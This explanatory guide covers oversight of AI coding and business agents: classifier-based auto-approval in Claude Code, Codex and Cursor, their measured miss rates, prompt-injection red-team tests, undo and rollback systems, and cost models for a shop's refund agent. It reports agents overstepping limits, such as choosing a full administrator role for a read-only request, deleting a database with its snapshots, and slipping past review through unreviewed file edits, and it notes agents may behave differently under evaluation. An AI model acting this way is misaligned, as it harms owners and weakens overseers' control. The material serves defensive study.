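When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Someone at Anthropic once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

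If the shop's refund agent worked this way, the classifier would receive the employee's request to refund a duplicate charge and the agent's call to refund $80. It could flag an attempt by the agent to change the payout settings. But it couldn't check whether the charge was a duplicate, because it wouldn't receive the payment records.

### Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. Its Auto-review feature judges only requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four denials the agent found a safer alternative,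 and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests.

Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it sees tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts. Cursor's classifier can open files in the project. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, explain that a command to run a script may be safe or unsafe depending on the script's contents. The extra information helps a reviewer judge what an action will do, but it also exposes the reviewer to text an attacker may have written.

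| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Most commands and outside calls, but not ordinary edits to project files | Requests to go outside the sandbox | Actions that no allowlist or sandbox covers |
| When repeated blocks stop the agent | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews | Not published |
| Who reviews by default | The classifier | The user (as of May 2026) | The classifier, for new users |

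By late November 2026, auto mode was the default on every plan for sessions that people start in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic's documentation. Runs without a person present start in manual mode, as do sessions in organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. The source for Codex's default is a May 2026 post, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026). Other products have copied the general design. Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*, for instance, combines fixed rules with a classifier in two stages.

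### How often the reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can wrongly block a safe action or miss a dangerous one. Anthropic measured both kinds of error on three sets of actions before it made auto mode the default:

| Test set | Error | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Safe action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
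| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. Dangerous actions are rare, so needless blocks can outnumber useful ones even if only a small share of safe actions are blocked. If ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, auto mode would block about eight of those and 40 safe ones. This is tolerable because the agent usually only has to try again after a needless block.

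The 17% is about nine missed actions out of 52. With a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. Anthropic instead took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

OpenAI's figures look better, but they come from synthetic tests, which are easier to control. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 90.3% of cases of overreach and 99.3% of prompt injections that ran an attacker's code, exposed secrets or uploaded data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included, mostly because the reviewer rated the extra cases as not serious enough to stop. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once.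 They tested it on 6,122 labeled actions from Cursor's own developers and on synthetic dangerous cases, but they don't publish a miss rate. A low interruption rate doesn't show that a reviewer is safe, because a reviewer that approved every action would have a rate of zero.

### Harm in real sessions

In August 2026, along with its study of paid testers, Anthropic published a comparison of manual approval and auto mode in real sessions. The comparison covered sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

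This is evidence about actual use, but it doesn't establish that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't publish how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. Suppose they flagged one manual session in 1,000 but three auto mode sessions in 1,000. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate. The model that graded the harm could also have made mistakes.

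### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

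Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes the attacks Anthropic used to make the improvements, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement is general. Because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, the 7% doesn't predict auto mode's miss rate in ordinary work.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex. The company ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each:

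| Agent | Successful attacks without automated review | Successful attacks with automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The results in the table reflect the agents' own resistance to attacks more than the effectiveness of their reviewers. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without help, so auto mode had very little to stop. Auto-review and the sandbox together reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 69%. The test used versions from July, and OpenAI released a new Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs built its own browser connection for both agents, which left out the protections in each company's browser products.

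Attacks could still succeed even though none did in 720 attempts. Ten runs of one scenario aren't ten independent tests, and if only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. Willison (2026) responded that he would like more independent confirmation. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger later reported a working attack against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Anthropic replied that auto mode relies on a best-effort classifier and isn't a security guarantee.

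### A test with ambiguous instructions

An independent test without any attackers produced a much less favorable result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as canceling old computing jobs, deleting old files or branches, and restarting faulty services. The researchers varied how clearly each request named its target, how many things it could affect, and whether it involved a test system or a shared one.

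The requests placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. In one case, the agent was allowed to cancel job "job-dev-4812-a" but not "job-dev-4812-s". For each request, a fixed rule about the ticket number, owner and system determined which targets the user had authorized. A model then compared every change the agent attempted with the authorized targets. In a sample of 50 actions, a human reviewer agreed with the model on 44, and reversing the six disputed labels would barely have changed the results.

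| | Actions that went to the classifier | File edits that skipped it | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 91 | 51 | 142 |
| Unsafe actions allowed | 64 (70.3%) | 51 (100%) | 115 (81.0%) |
| Safe actions | 69 | 42 | 111 |
| Safe actions blocked | 22 (31.9%) | None | 22 (19.8%) |

Auto mode missed most of the unsafe actions and blocked some safe ones. The agent completed 32.8% of the requests safely with it, compared with 29.7% without permission checks. It helped most with restarting services, where the share rose from 43.8% to 59.4%. The classifier caught somewhat more of the unsafe actions on shared and production systems than on less important ones, but it also blocked more of the safe actions there, 34.8% compared with 9.2%.

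Deleting old files accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. In many of these cases the agent couldn't find the usual command and instead edited a project file that recorded which objects existed. Auto mode doesn't review ordinary edits to project files, so the agent bypassed review without trying to. Excluding the file-deletion requests, auto mode still missed 37 of 58 unsafe actions (64%).

Stating the target more clearly did not consistently change the share of unsafe actions that auto mode missed. It missed 80.8% after the most explicit requests and 87.8% after the vaguest, but the lowest rate, 72.7%, was at a level of clarity in between.

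### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

A miss rate depends on which dangerous actions are in the test. Anthropic's 52 cases came from everyday work, and a person had noticed something wrong with each of them. Ji and colleagues built their cases around boundaries that are hard to see. A classifier can recognize that deleting a production database is dangerous and still be unable to tell which of two similar jobs belongs to the user.

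The two tests also define authorization differently. Anthropic relied on what people refused or flagged in actual sessions, while Ji and colleagues applied a fixed rule to every target. An employee might not object to losing an old file with the wrong ticket number, but the stress test counts the loss as a violation.

Coverage matters as well. If k is the share of unsafe actions that skip the classifier, and m is the share it misses among those it reviews, the overall miss rate is

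M = k + (1 − k) × m

In the stress test, the classifier never reviewed 36% of the actions it should have blocked, and it missed 70% of those it did review, so its overall miss rate was 81%. Even if it had missed only 17% of the actions it reviewed, the overall rate would have been 47%. Better judgment can't bring that rate below 36%, the share that was never reviewed. Anthropic doesn't say how many of its 52 cases involved file edits, so nobody can work out how much of the gap between its result and the stress test's comes from unreviewed actions.

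Differences between versions probably explain little of it, because both results date from the first weeks of auto mode. But auto mode has changed since then, which is a good reason not to apply either number to the product at the end of 2026. Anthropic has changed the default classifier model, and the classifier now receives information about unsaved work before Claude Code runs a command that could discard it. The rules also now generally allow changes sent straight to a project's main branch, which auto mode originally blocked.

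Ji and colleagues see no contradiction between the two figures and warn against applying their stress-test figure to ordinary use. That figure is the better guide for an owner whose agent tidies up a shared system where other people's work looks much like her own. Anthropic's figure is a closer match for writing code in a private project, though it comes from only 52 cases.

### What the classifier cannot know

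In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger. For example, it detected that a command would overwrite the project's history but treated an earlier remark such as "clean up the PR" as permission. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

A user's clear permission may not be enough, because the user may have no right to give it. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defenses that limit agents' privileges, found that auto mode allowed every tested call when the instruction came from the user. If an employee who may refund up to $100 clearly asks the agent for a $500 refund, the classifier has no record of her limit, so the payment system has to enforce it. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets outside the organization, even if the user asks,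 and companies can add other prohibitions.

The classifier also has no information about a resource's value unless someone supplies it. By default, it treats the project folder and the code repositories already connected to it as trusted. Anthropic asks companies to list their other trusted repositories, storage and web domains, because the classifier treats any destination not on the list as external. But a list of trusted places doesn't show whether a storage volume holds the only current copy of a company's bookings.

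A reviewing model can't always tell from a command what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly what the user had requested, but the command had side effects. A deployment tool replaced a source file with a comment, and a command to update a database deleted three of its tables. The paper's system first ran each command in a sandbox and gave the reviewing model a short report of what had changed. In the second case, the report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, which was enough to justify blocking the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update it needed.

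The trial run added about half a second to each allowed command. It works for files and databases that a program can copy. Refunds and emails are harder to test this way because the command sends the actual payment or message unless the service offers a test version.

### Fixed rules and people for the worst cases

For an action that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that denies it before the classifier evaluates it. Auto mode also applies limits that a user types, such as "don't push", but the classifier rereads them from the conversation each time. A limit is therefore lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message that contained it.

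Other actions are sometimes necessary but could do great damage, such as a planned change to a live database. Anthropic presents auto mode as safer than typical manual approval, but its advice that users review such changes themselves still makes sense if they pay close attention. An extra human check is worthwhile when

p × m × h × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is dangerous, m is the share of dangerous actions the classifier misses, h is the share of those misses the person catches, L is the loss and c is the cost of her time.

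Suppose one planned database change in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier misses 17% of dangerous changes, and a mistake costs $500,000. An engineer who catches half of the misses saves $42.50 per change on average, which justifies a ten-minute review that costs $15. The paid testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. At that rate, the engineer's review saves only $4.25, less than it costs. For a command whose worst result is a $500 loss, even an engineer who catches half of the misses saves only about four cents.

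Claude Code lets an owner combine review by a person with review by a model. She can add a rule that always requires a person's approval for certain commands and leave the rest to auto mode. The engineer then gets a single request before the database changes, instead of having to find it among 200 routine ones.

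## Making actions reversible

Approval and automated review make harmful actions less likely, but they don't help after one has run. An owner can limit the damage by making sure in advance that the agent's actions can be undone.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes by what it takes to reverse them. In the shop they might look like this:

| Class | Example | Cost of reversing it |
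|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Looking up an order | None |
| Has an exact inverse | Adding a label to an order | Usually small |
| Has only a compensation | Charging a card, which the shop can refund | Always something |
| Has no remedy | Sending one customer's address to another | Impossible at any price |

Once an agent has taken an action of the third class, a better model or prompt can't remove the cost of compensating for it. Whether anyone can undo an action therefore depends mostly on the service where it happens and on what the owner prepared beforehand.

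### Techniques and what they need

With soft deletion, a service hides a deleted item but keeps the data for a fixed time. The service has to offer a way to restore the data, and the agent must not be able to cut the time short. Roboflow, which makes software for training image-recognition models, keeps deleted projects for 30 days, according to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*. But users can also empty the trash immediately, so an agent with permission to delete projects and empty the trash could destroy a project in two steps.

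A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. It needs to be stored where the agent's credential can't reach it. Restoring a snapshot erases every change made since it was taken, so an owner who takes one a day and restores the latest loses 12 hours of changes on average.

Version control systems such as Git keep every committed version of a file, so a developer can go back to any of them. They can't restore changes that nobody has committed or files they don't track, such as those outside the project's directory.

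An agent can also work on a copy that someone merges later, as with a pull request. The service has to support separate copies and show how they differ from the original. Railway's dashboard does this for changes to servers and databases, which it lists and applies only when the user deploys them.

In a dry run, the service reports what a request would do without doing it. Amazon's cloud and Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers, offer dry runs for some operations. A dry run prevents a mistake instead of undoing it, and its result can be out of date by the time the agent sends the real request.

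Delayed sending holds a message in a queue for a few minutes so that someone can cancel it. The queue has to be outside the agent's control. Zhou and Zhang point out that a queued message may no longer be authorized by the time it is due to go out, for example if an employee has withdrawn her approval or the customer's address has changed. The program that releases the message should therefore check the permission again before sending it.

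A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Most modern databases support transactions, but a transaction can't take back an email that the agent sent during it. Other users may also have to wait while a transaction is open.

A compensating action offsets an earlier one, as a refund offsets a charge. The service must offer that action, and somebody must have permission to use it. Compensation can also cause new errors. For example, if a payment company issues a refund but its confirmation gets lost, an agent that tries again may refund the customer twice. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, found severe duplication of this kind. Its main results come from two small open models and only 12 independent groups of tasks, so they don't show how often stronger agents would do it. A shop can prevent the second refund by giving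 each refund a unique number and reusing that number when the agent retries, if the payment company rejects repeated numbers.

### Railway's 48-hour window

Railway introduced a waiting period for deleted projects in March 2025 (*Changelog #0230*, 2025) and later extended it to volumes. Users who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to cancel, but until April 2026 a deletion through the API took effect immediately, which is how PocketOS lost its database.

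Railway changed the API within days. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on May 1, volumes deleted through the API now also stay recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting a volume's backups too.

*How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier post by Abdelwahab, explains how the delay works. The system schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. If someone cancels, it clears the scheduled time and restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data. In the code he published, a request that lacked the delay setting or the user's identity deleted the data immediately. It would be safer to wait by default and require a special permission to skip the delay, because a forgotten setting would then only use some extra storage.

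An owner also has to know exactly what a recovery window covers. Before the 2026 change, a customer who had deleted a whole environment asked for it back 24 hours later. Railway replied that the deletion was final and that its post about the 48-hour window didn't cover environments, according to ebuka101's thread, *accidental deletions of live environment 83c791bf*. In July 2026, another customer deleted a development database by mistake and reattached its volume to a service within the window, but couldn't open the files. The volume was still marked for deletion, the customer writes in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. Other services have no window. Akamai warns in *Delete a volume* that deleting a volume through its API "cannot be undone".

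### What an undo window is worth

The expected loss per action with an undo window is

p × [d × c + (1 − d) × L]

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that someone notices in time, c is the cost of undoing it and L is the full loss. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, the full loss is $100,000, undoing it costs $500 and someone notices in time in 95% of cases. The expected loss is then

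0.001 × [0.95 × $500 + 0.05 × $100,000] = $5.48

or about $5.50 per action. Without a way to undo it, the expected loss would be $100. Almost all of the remaining $5.50 comes from the 5% of cases that nobody notices, so the result depends heavily on d:

| Chance of noticing in time | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|
| 0% | $100.00 |
| 50% | $50.25 |
| 80% | $20.40 |
| 95% | $5.48 |
| 99% | $1.50 |

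Each additional percentage point is worth about a dollar per action, while halving the cost of recovery from $500 to $250 would save only 24 cents.

The chance of noticing in time depends on both monitoring and the length of the window. In a simple model where someone is equally likely to notice in any given hour,

d = 1 − e^(−W/T)

where W is the length of the window and T is the average time it takes to notice. With a 48-hour window and an average of 16 hours, d is 95%. If noticing takes 48 hours on average, d falls to 63% and the expected loss rises to about $37. A 96-hour window would bring it back down to about $14. Doubling the window and halving the time to notice have the same effect on d, but faster monitoring also shortens the outage.

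Real mistakes don't follow this model exactly. If an agent deletes an office's database on Friday evening, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. A missing live database is also much easier to notice than a few wrong figures in an archive. An email to the administrators helps in both cases, if somebody reads it and the agent can't delete it.

The formula also holds only if the undo works. If restoring the data fails one time in ten, the $5.50 becomes about $15, so an owner should practice restoring before she needs to. An owner who trusts the window may also give her agent riskier work, but in this example harmful actions would have to become about 18 times as common before the window cost more than it saved.

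### Systems built around undo

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *GoEX* that people should check the result of an agent's action instead of approving it beforehand. They argued that a result is often easier to judge than a proposed command, but that checking afterward requires a way to undo the action.

GoEX keeps a table that pairs each type of request with a request that reverses it. If the table has no entry, a language model writes the reverse request, and GoEX records whether it worked. The model can be wrong once for each new type of request. A developer who can't accept this can fill in the table by hand and restrict the agent to the requests in it. For files and databases, the user can choose between a reverse operation written by the model and the built-in methods of Git or database transactions. GoEX tests the model's operation on a copy first, but the built-in methods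 are more reliable. If an action can't be reversed, GoEX limits access instead, for instance by letting the agent read email but not send it.

The design also shows that undoing an action can require more access than taking it. A program with full control of a database can restore an earlier version, while one that uses an ordinary Gmail account may have to save its own copy of each email before deleting it. Giving this extra access to a separate program is safer, because an agent that controls the backups can also destroy them. Patil and colleagues built the system but didn't measure how well it worked.

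Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, did measure the effect of undo. STRATUS is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. Two of them can only read, one makes changes and one undoes them. Each attempt at a repair goes through these steps:

1. STRATUS records the current state of the system.
2. The repairing agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. STRATUS compares a severity score before and after. The score is a weighted sum of alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity.
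4. If the score is no worse, the changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them, starting with the latest, and the repairing agent can try something else.

STRATUS refuses any action it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can. Instead of deleting a file, for example, it moves the file to backup storage. The researchers compared this system with two versions that had no undo, on 13 simulated repair problems:

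| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Tries again from wherever the last attempt ended | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Undoes the failed attempt, then tries again | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Trying again helped very little unless the agent first cleaned up after its failed attempt, so undo made the agent much more useful as well as safer. But the test had only 13 problems and used GPT-4o, and a newer model might need fewer attempts. On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS solved nine, but in eight problems it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected programs, whereas many real faults would come back.

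The safety guarantee is also limited because it compares only the states before and after an attempt. In one of the researchers' examples, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. On a live service, customers would have experienced the worse outage until then. The guarantee also assumes that the undo restores the earlier state exactly, which Chen, Pan and colleagues concede is difficult when an action affects other systems.

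Some newer systems hold back outside effects. *Cordon* (2026) treats a whole task as a transaction. If the shop's agent had to correct an order, issue a refund and write to the customer, Cordon would let it change the order in a recoverable way and hold the refund and the email until it had checked all three together. Once it releases the refund and the email, it no longer treats them as recoverable. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) also holds irreversible effects until the end, and it compensates for reversible ones if the task fails. It recovered cleanly more often in tests with deliberately introduced faults, but it prevents an irreversible action from taking effect early only if someone has classified the action correctly.

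It is hard to classify tools by how reversible their actions are. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated the reversibility of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, their ratings differed from those derived from the servers' own labels. A reviewer working with an AI then settled on ratings for 148 tools, and only 75 of those matched the researchers' ratings. With only one reviewer, it is impossible to tell whose ratings were right more often, but a system that relies on such labels will hold back some harmless actions and release some irreversible ones.

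An agent may need its memory restored along with its files. If a program restores an earlier version of a project but leaves the conversation unchanged, the agent may rely on a file that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together but keeps information from the failed attempt so that the agent can try something different.

Most of these systems exist only in research. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that the evidence for practices such as rollback comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, and very little comes from live agent applications.

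### What stays done

Some effects remain even if the undo works as designed. If a shop's agent sends a customer list to the wrong person, the shop can revoke access to the file but can't make the recipient forget or delete its contents. GoEX's example of an undo is deleting a sent Slack message, which helps only if nobody has read it.

A payment can become hard to recover. The shop can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but if she has already spent it, getting the money back depends on her cooperation or on a legal claim that may cost more than $80.

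Other people may also have acted on the mistake. If the agent enters a wrong stock figure and a buyer orders 500 pairs of shoes because of it, correcting the figure doesn't cancel the order.

A backup can't undo an action that also deletes the backup. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion. Copies in other regions didn't save the data, but a backup with another company did, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*, by the software company Prisma, mentions a coding agent that deleted a database and its snapshots.

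### How reversible steps add up

An agent can cause permanent damage through steps that would each be reversible on their own. Suppose the shop asks an agent to reduce its storage costs. The agent turns off the nightly backup, which anyone could turn on again. It then cuts the time that deleted files stay in the trash from 30 days to zero, which is also easy to change back. Finally, it deletes a folder of old invoices, which would normally go to the trash but is now gone for good. A reviewer who judged each step separately might have approved all three, so changes to backups and waiting periods need stricter permission than ordinary deletions do.

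Changes made after an agent acts can also make its actions harder to undo. In controlled tests with files, Git and a small database, Waghmare and Sufi found that recovery depended on what the system had saved beforehand and what had changed since. For instance, if an agent changes 200 prices on Monday and employees correct 30 of them on Tuesday, restoring Monday morning's snapshot also erases those corrections.

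An owner is less likely to be able to fully reverse a long sequence of actions than a short one. If each undo works 98% of the time, independently of the others, the owner can fully reverse 20 actions only 67% of the time.

Small unrecoverable losses can add up too, especially across several agents. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulates 50 purchasing agents at a company that can tolerate a loss of $250,000 a day. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 on an order, and on average the company can recover 75% of the price if it changes its mind. When a supplier's prices jump, many of the agents buy at the same time. Every order stays within its limit, but in all 300 runs the combined loss exceeded what the company could tolerate, averaging 2.4 times that amount. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times that amount.

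Mohammadi's remedy is a shared account that a trusted program keeps outside the agents' control. The account charges for the loss that would remain after recovery, whereas elastic least privilege charges an agent for the permissions it holds. The program charges 52% of each order's price, a cautious figure because the unrecoverable share is smaller in 95% of cases. A $15,000 order therefore uses $7,800 of the $250,000 budget, and the program refuses any order that would exceed what remains. About 32 such orders fit, with an average combined loss of $120,000.

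With this budget, none of the 300 runs exceeded the limit. When an attack split a $1.5 million transfer into many small orders, individual limits let the whole amount through, while the budget let through $459,000. Stopping the agents once losses became visible worked less well. Even with instant detection, losses ended slightly above the limit, and with a delay of 5% of the trading day, they reached 2.2 times the limit.

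The budget also blocked useful work. All ordinary purchases went through before the price jump, but only 14% did during the rush, and later purchases had to wait for a new budget. The protection depends on correct prices. When the program charged half the proper amount, 32% of runs exceeded the limit. When the price jump also reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%, 59% exceeded it, although the account still showed the company within its budget.

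Agents may well make the same mistake together. In AgentDojo records that Mohammadi analyzed, an average of 84% of agents that encountered the same hidden instruction took the same outside action. But a small company may not need a shared budget, because individual limits kept ten agents within the company's tolerance in the simulation.

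## Choosing a level of access and widening it

Narrow credentials, approval and undo all cost something, so an owner has to compare them in the same unit. For one class of action, such as refunding duplicate charges, the net value of an arrangement per case is

net = B − r − (1 − c) × E

B is the benefit, r is the cost of review, E is the expected loss without review, and c is the share of that loss that review prevents. The owner finds E by listing what could go wrong, multiplying the chance of each outcome by its cost, and adding up the results. If someone can undo an action in time, the owner uses the cost of undoing it instead.

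### Four ways to run the refund agent

In an invented example, the shop's agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, and each error costs $200 if nobody catches it. If the agent only recommends, it saves $2 of an employee's time per case, after subtracting the time she spends reading its recommendations. She catches four out of five errors, so the expected loss is $0.40 per case and the net value is $1.60.

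With an administrator's key, the agent does the whole job and saves $6 per case. Errors now cost the full $2 per case on average, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack or serious mistake costing $500,000 adds another $5. The shop therefore loses an average of $1 per case.

The shop could keep the administrator's key and have an employee approve every action, at $1.50 a case. If she prevents 13.6% of the harm, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers blocked, the expected loss falls only from $7 to $6.05. The shop then has a net loss of about $1.55 a case, which is more than it would lose without approval.

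Finally, the shop could give the agent a credential that can refund up to $50 and do nothing else. This covers 80% of cases, and the agent only makes recommendations for the rest, including the customer who paid $80 twice. An error under the cap costs at most $50, or $0.50 per case on average, so the net value is

0.8 × ($6 − $0.50) + 0.2 × $1.60 = $4.72

| Arrangement | Saves | Cost of approval | Expected loss | Net per case |
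|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | $2.00 | None | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| Broad access | $6.00 | None | $7.00 | −$1.00 |
| Broad access with approval | $6.00 | $1.50 | $6.05 | −$1.55 |
| Refunds up to $50, advice for the rest | $5.20 | None | $0.48 | $4.72 |

Advice on large refunds may be worth less than the average of $1.60, because errors on them cost more. Even if that advice were worth nothing, the capped credential would net $4.40.

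Approval improves on unreviewed access only if it prevents more than r / E of the loss, or about 21% here (1.50 / 7). The employee would have to prevent 36% of the loss for the shop to break even and 59% to do better than advice alone. Even if she prevented all of the loss, the net would be $4.50, less than with the capped credential. For refunds under the cap, approval would always lose money, because it costs $1.50 to prevent an expected loss of $0.50.

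Broad access can look profitable for years. If the shop handles 12,000 cases a year, the chance of the $500,000 loss is about 11% a year. In a year without that loss, the shop gains about $4 a case, or $48,000, and the manager may conclude that the risk was exaggerated. With the capped credential, the shop would have gained about $57,000.

### When another option wins

The next table changes the assumptions and gives the net value per case for each arrangement.

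| Assumption | Advice only | Broad access | Broad access with approval | Capped credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $1.60 | −$1.00 | −$1.55 | $4.72 |
| Approval prevents 80% of the harm | $1.60 | −$1.00 | $3.10 | $4.72 |
| The cap covers only 10% of cases | $1.60 | −$1.00 | −$1.55 | $1.99 |
| Employees catch only 13.6% of errors in advice | $0.27 | −$1.00 | −$1.55 | $4.45 |
| The chance of the large loss is 1 in a million | $1.60 | $3.50 | $2.34 | $4.72 |
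| The same, and the agent gets only 0.1% of refunds wrong | $1.96 | $5.30 | $3.90 | $5.15 |

Broad access is better only in the last row, by 15 cents a case. The shop would gain about $1,800 a year on average but take on a 1.2% yearly chance of losing $500,000. A shop that would go bankrupt after such a loss should refuse broad access, because the average doesn't account for the business closing.

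If the payment company offers no narrow credential, approval is the best choice when the reviewer prevents more than 59% of the harm, and advice is better when she prevents less. Advice is also better for rare tasks. The capped credential gains $3.12 a case over advice, so if a developer charges $5,000 to build the limit, the shop needs about 1,600 cases to recover the money. At 200 cases a year, that would take eight years.

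A limit can also obstruct legitimate work, as Noyan's task classifier did on about a fifth of requests. The time employees spend on those cases reduces B.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, uses the term "excessive agency" for the weakness that lets an agent's faulty output cause damage. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three root causes, which an owner can turn into questions:

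- Does the agent have tools that the job doesn't need, such as one for payouts? (excessive functionality)
- Does its credential permit more than the job needs, such as access to the whole account? (excessive permissions)
- Does it take consequential steps that nobody checks? (excessive autonomy)

In the refund example, requiring approval limits only the agent's autonomy. The agent still has the payout tool and the wide credential, so the $500,000 loss can happen whenever the reviewer misses something. The capped credential removes both, and the agent can then handle small refunds without supervision.

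### Start with reading

The shop can't know that the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong until it measures the error rate. It can start by letting the agent read each complaint and record the refund it would make. An employee has to decide the same case without seeing that record, because people move toward recommendations they have seen, as the savers in the pension experiment did.

Suppose the agent and the employee agree on 950 of 1,000 cases. A second employee examines the 50 disagreements and finds that the agent was wrong in 20 of them. She also checks 100 of the cases where they agreed, because both may have made the same mistake, and finds one wrong refund. At that rate, nine or ten of the 950 would be wrong, which together with the 20 puts the agent's error rate at about 3%. Counting every disagreement as the agent's error would have given an estimate of 5%. At 3%, the capped credential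 would still net $3.76 a case, while broad access would lose $5.

Such a comparison can't reveal problems that arise only when the agent acts. A recorded refund can't go out twice because a confirmation got lost, and customers can't discover that the shop pays small claims automatically. Agents may also change their behavior during evaluations, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

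### Extend one class of action at a time

The shop might first let the agent refund duplicate charges up to $50, then raise the limit, then allow refunds for lost parcels. If it makes one change at a time, it will know which change caused any trouble. Microsoft recommends separate roles for gathering evidence and for fixing problems, with an extra approval step for deletions, exports and changes to privileges. With separate roles, the shop can give the agent permission to issue refunds without widening what it may read.

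Each extension needs its own calculation. Suppose raising the cap from $50 to $100 would let the agent handle 90% of cases instead of 80%. If errors on the small refunds still cost $50 and only errors on the new ones cost $100, the net value rises from $4.72 to $5.06. But if every error costs $100, for instance because attackers always use hidden instructions to make the agent refund the maximum, the net value falls to $4.66. The higher cap is worth adopting if most errors are ordinary mistakes, but not if most are attacks.

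The shop should write down in advance what will make it withdraw access, since after months of smooth operation it will be tempted to excuse the first bad sign. For the refund agent, the list might be:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| A refund goes to someone who didn't make the payment | Revoke the refund credential immediately |
| Five or more errors in a weekly sample of 200 refunds | Return to recommendations until someone finds the cause |
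| The agent looks for a credential outside its task | Stop the session and have a person examine it |
| The shop changes the model, the tools or the kind of complaint | Repeat the comparison with employees before restoring access |

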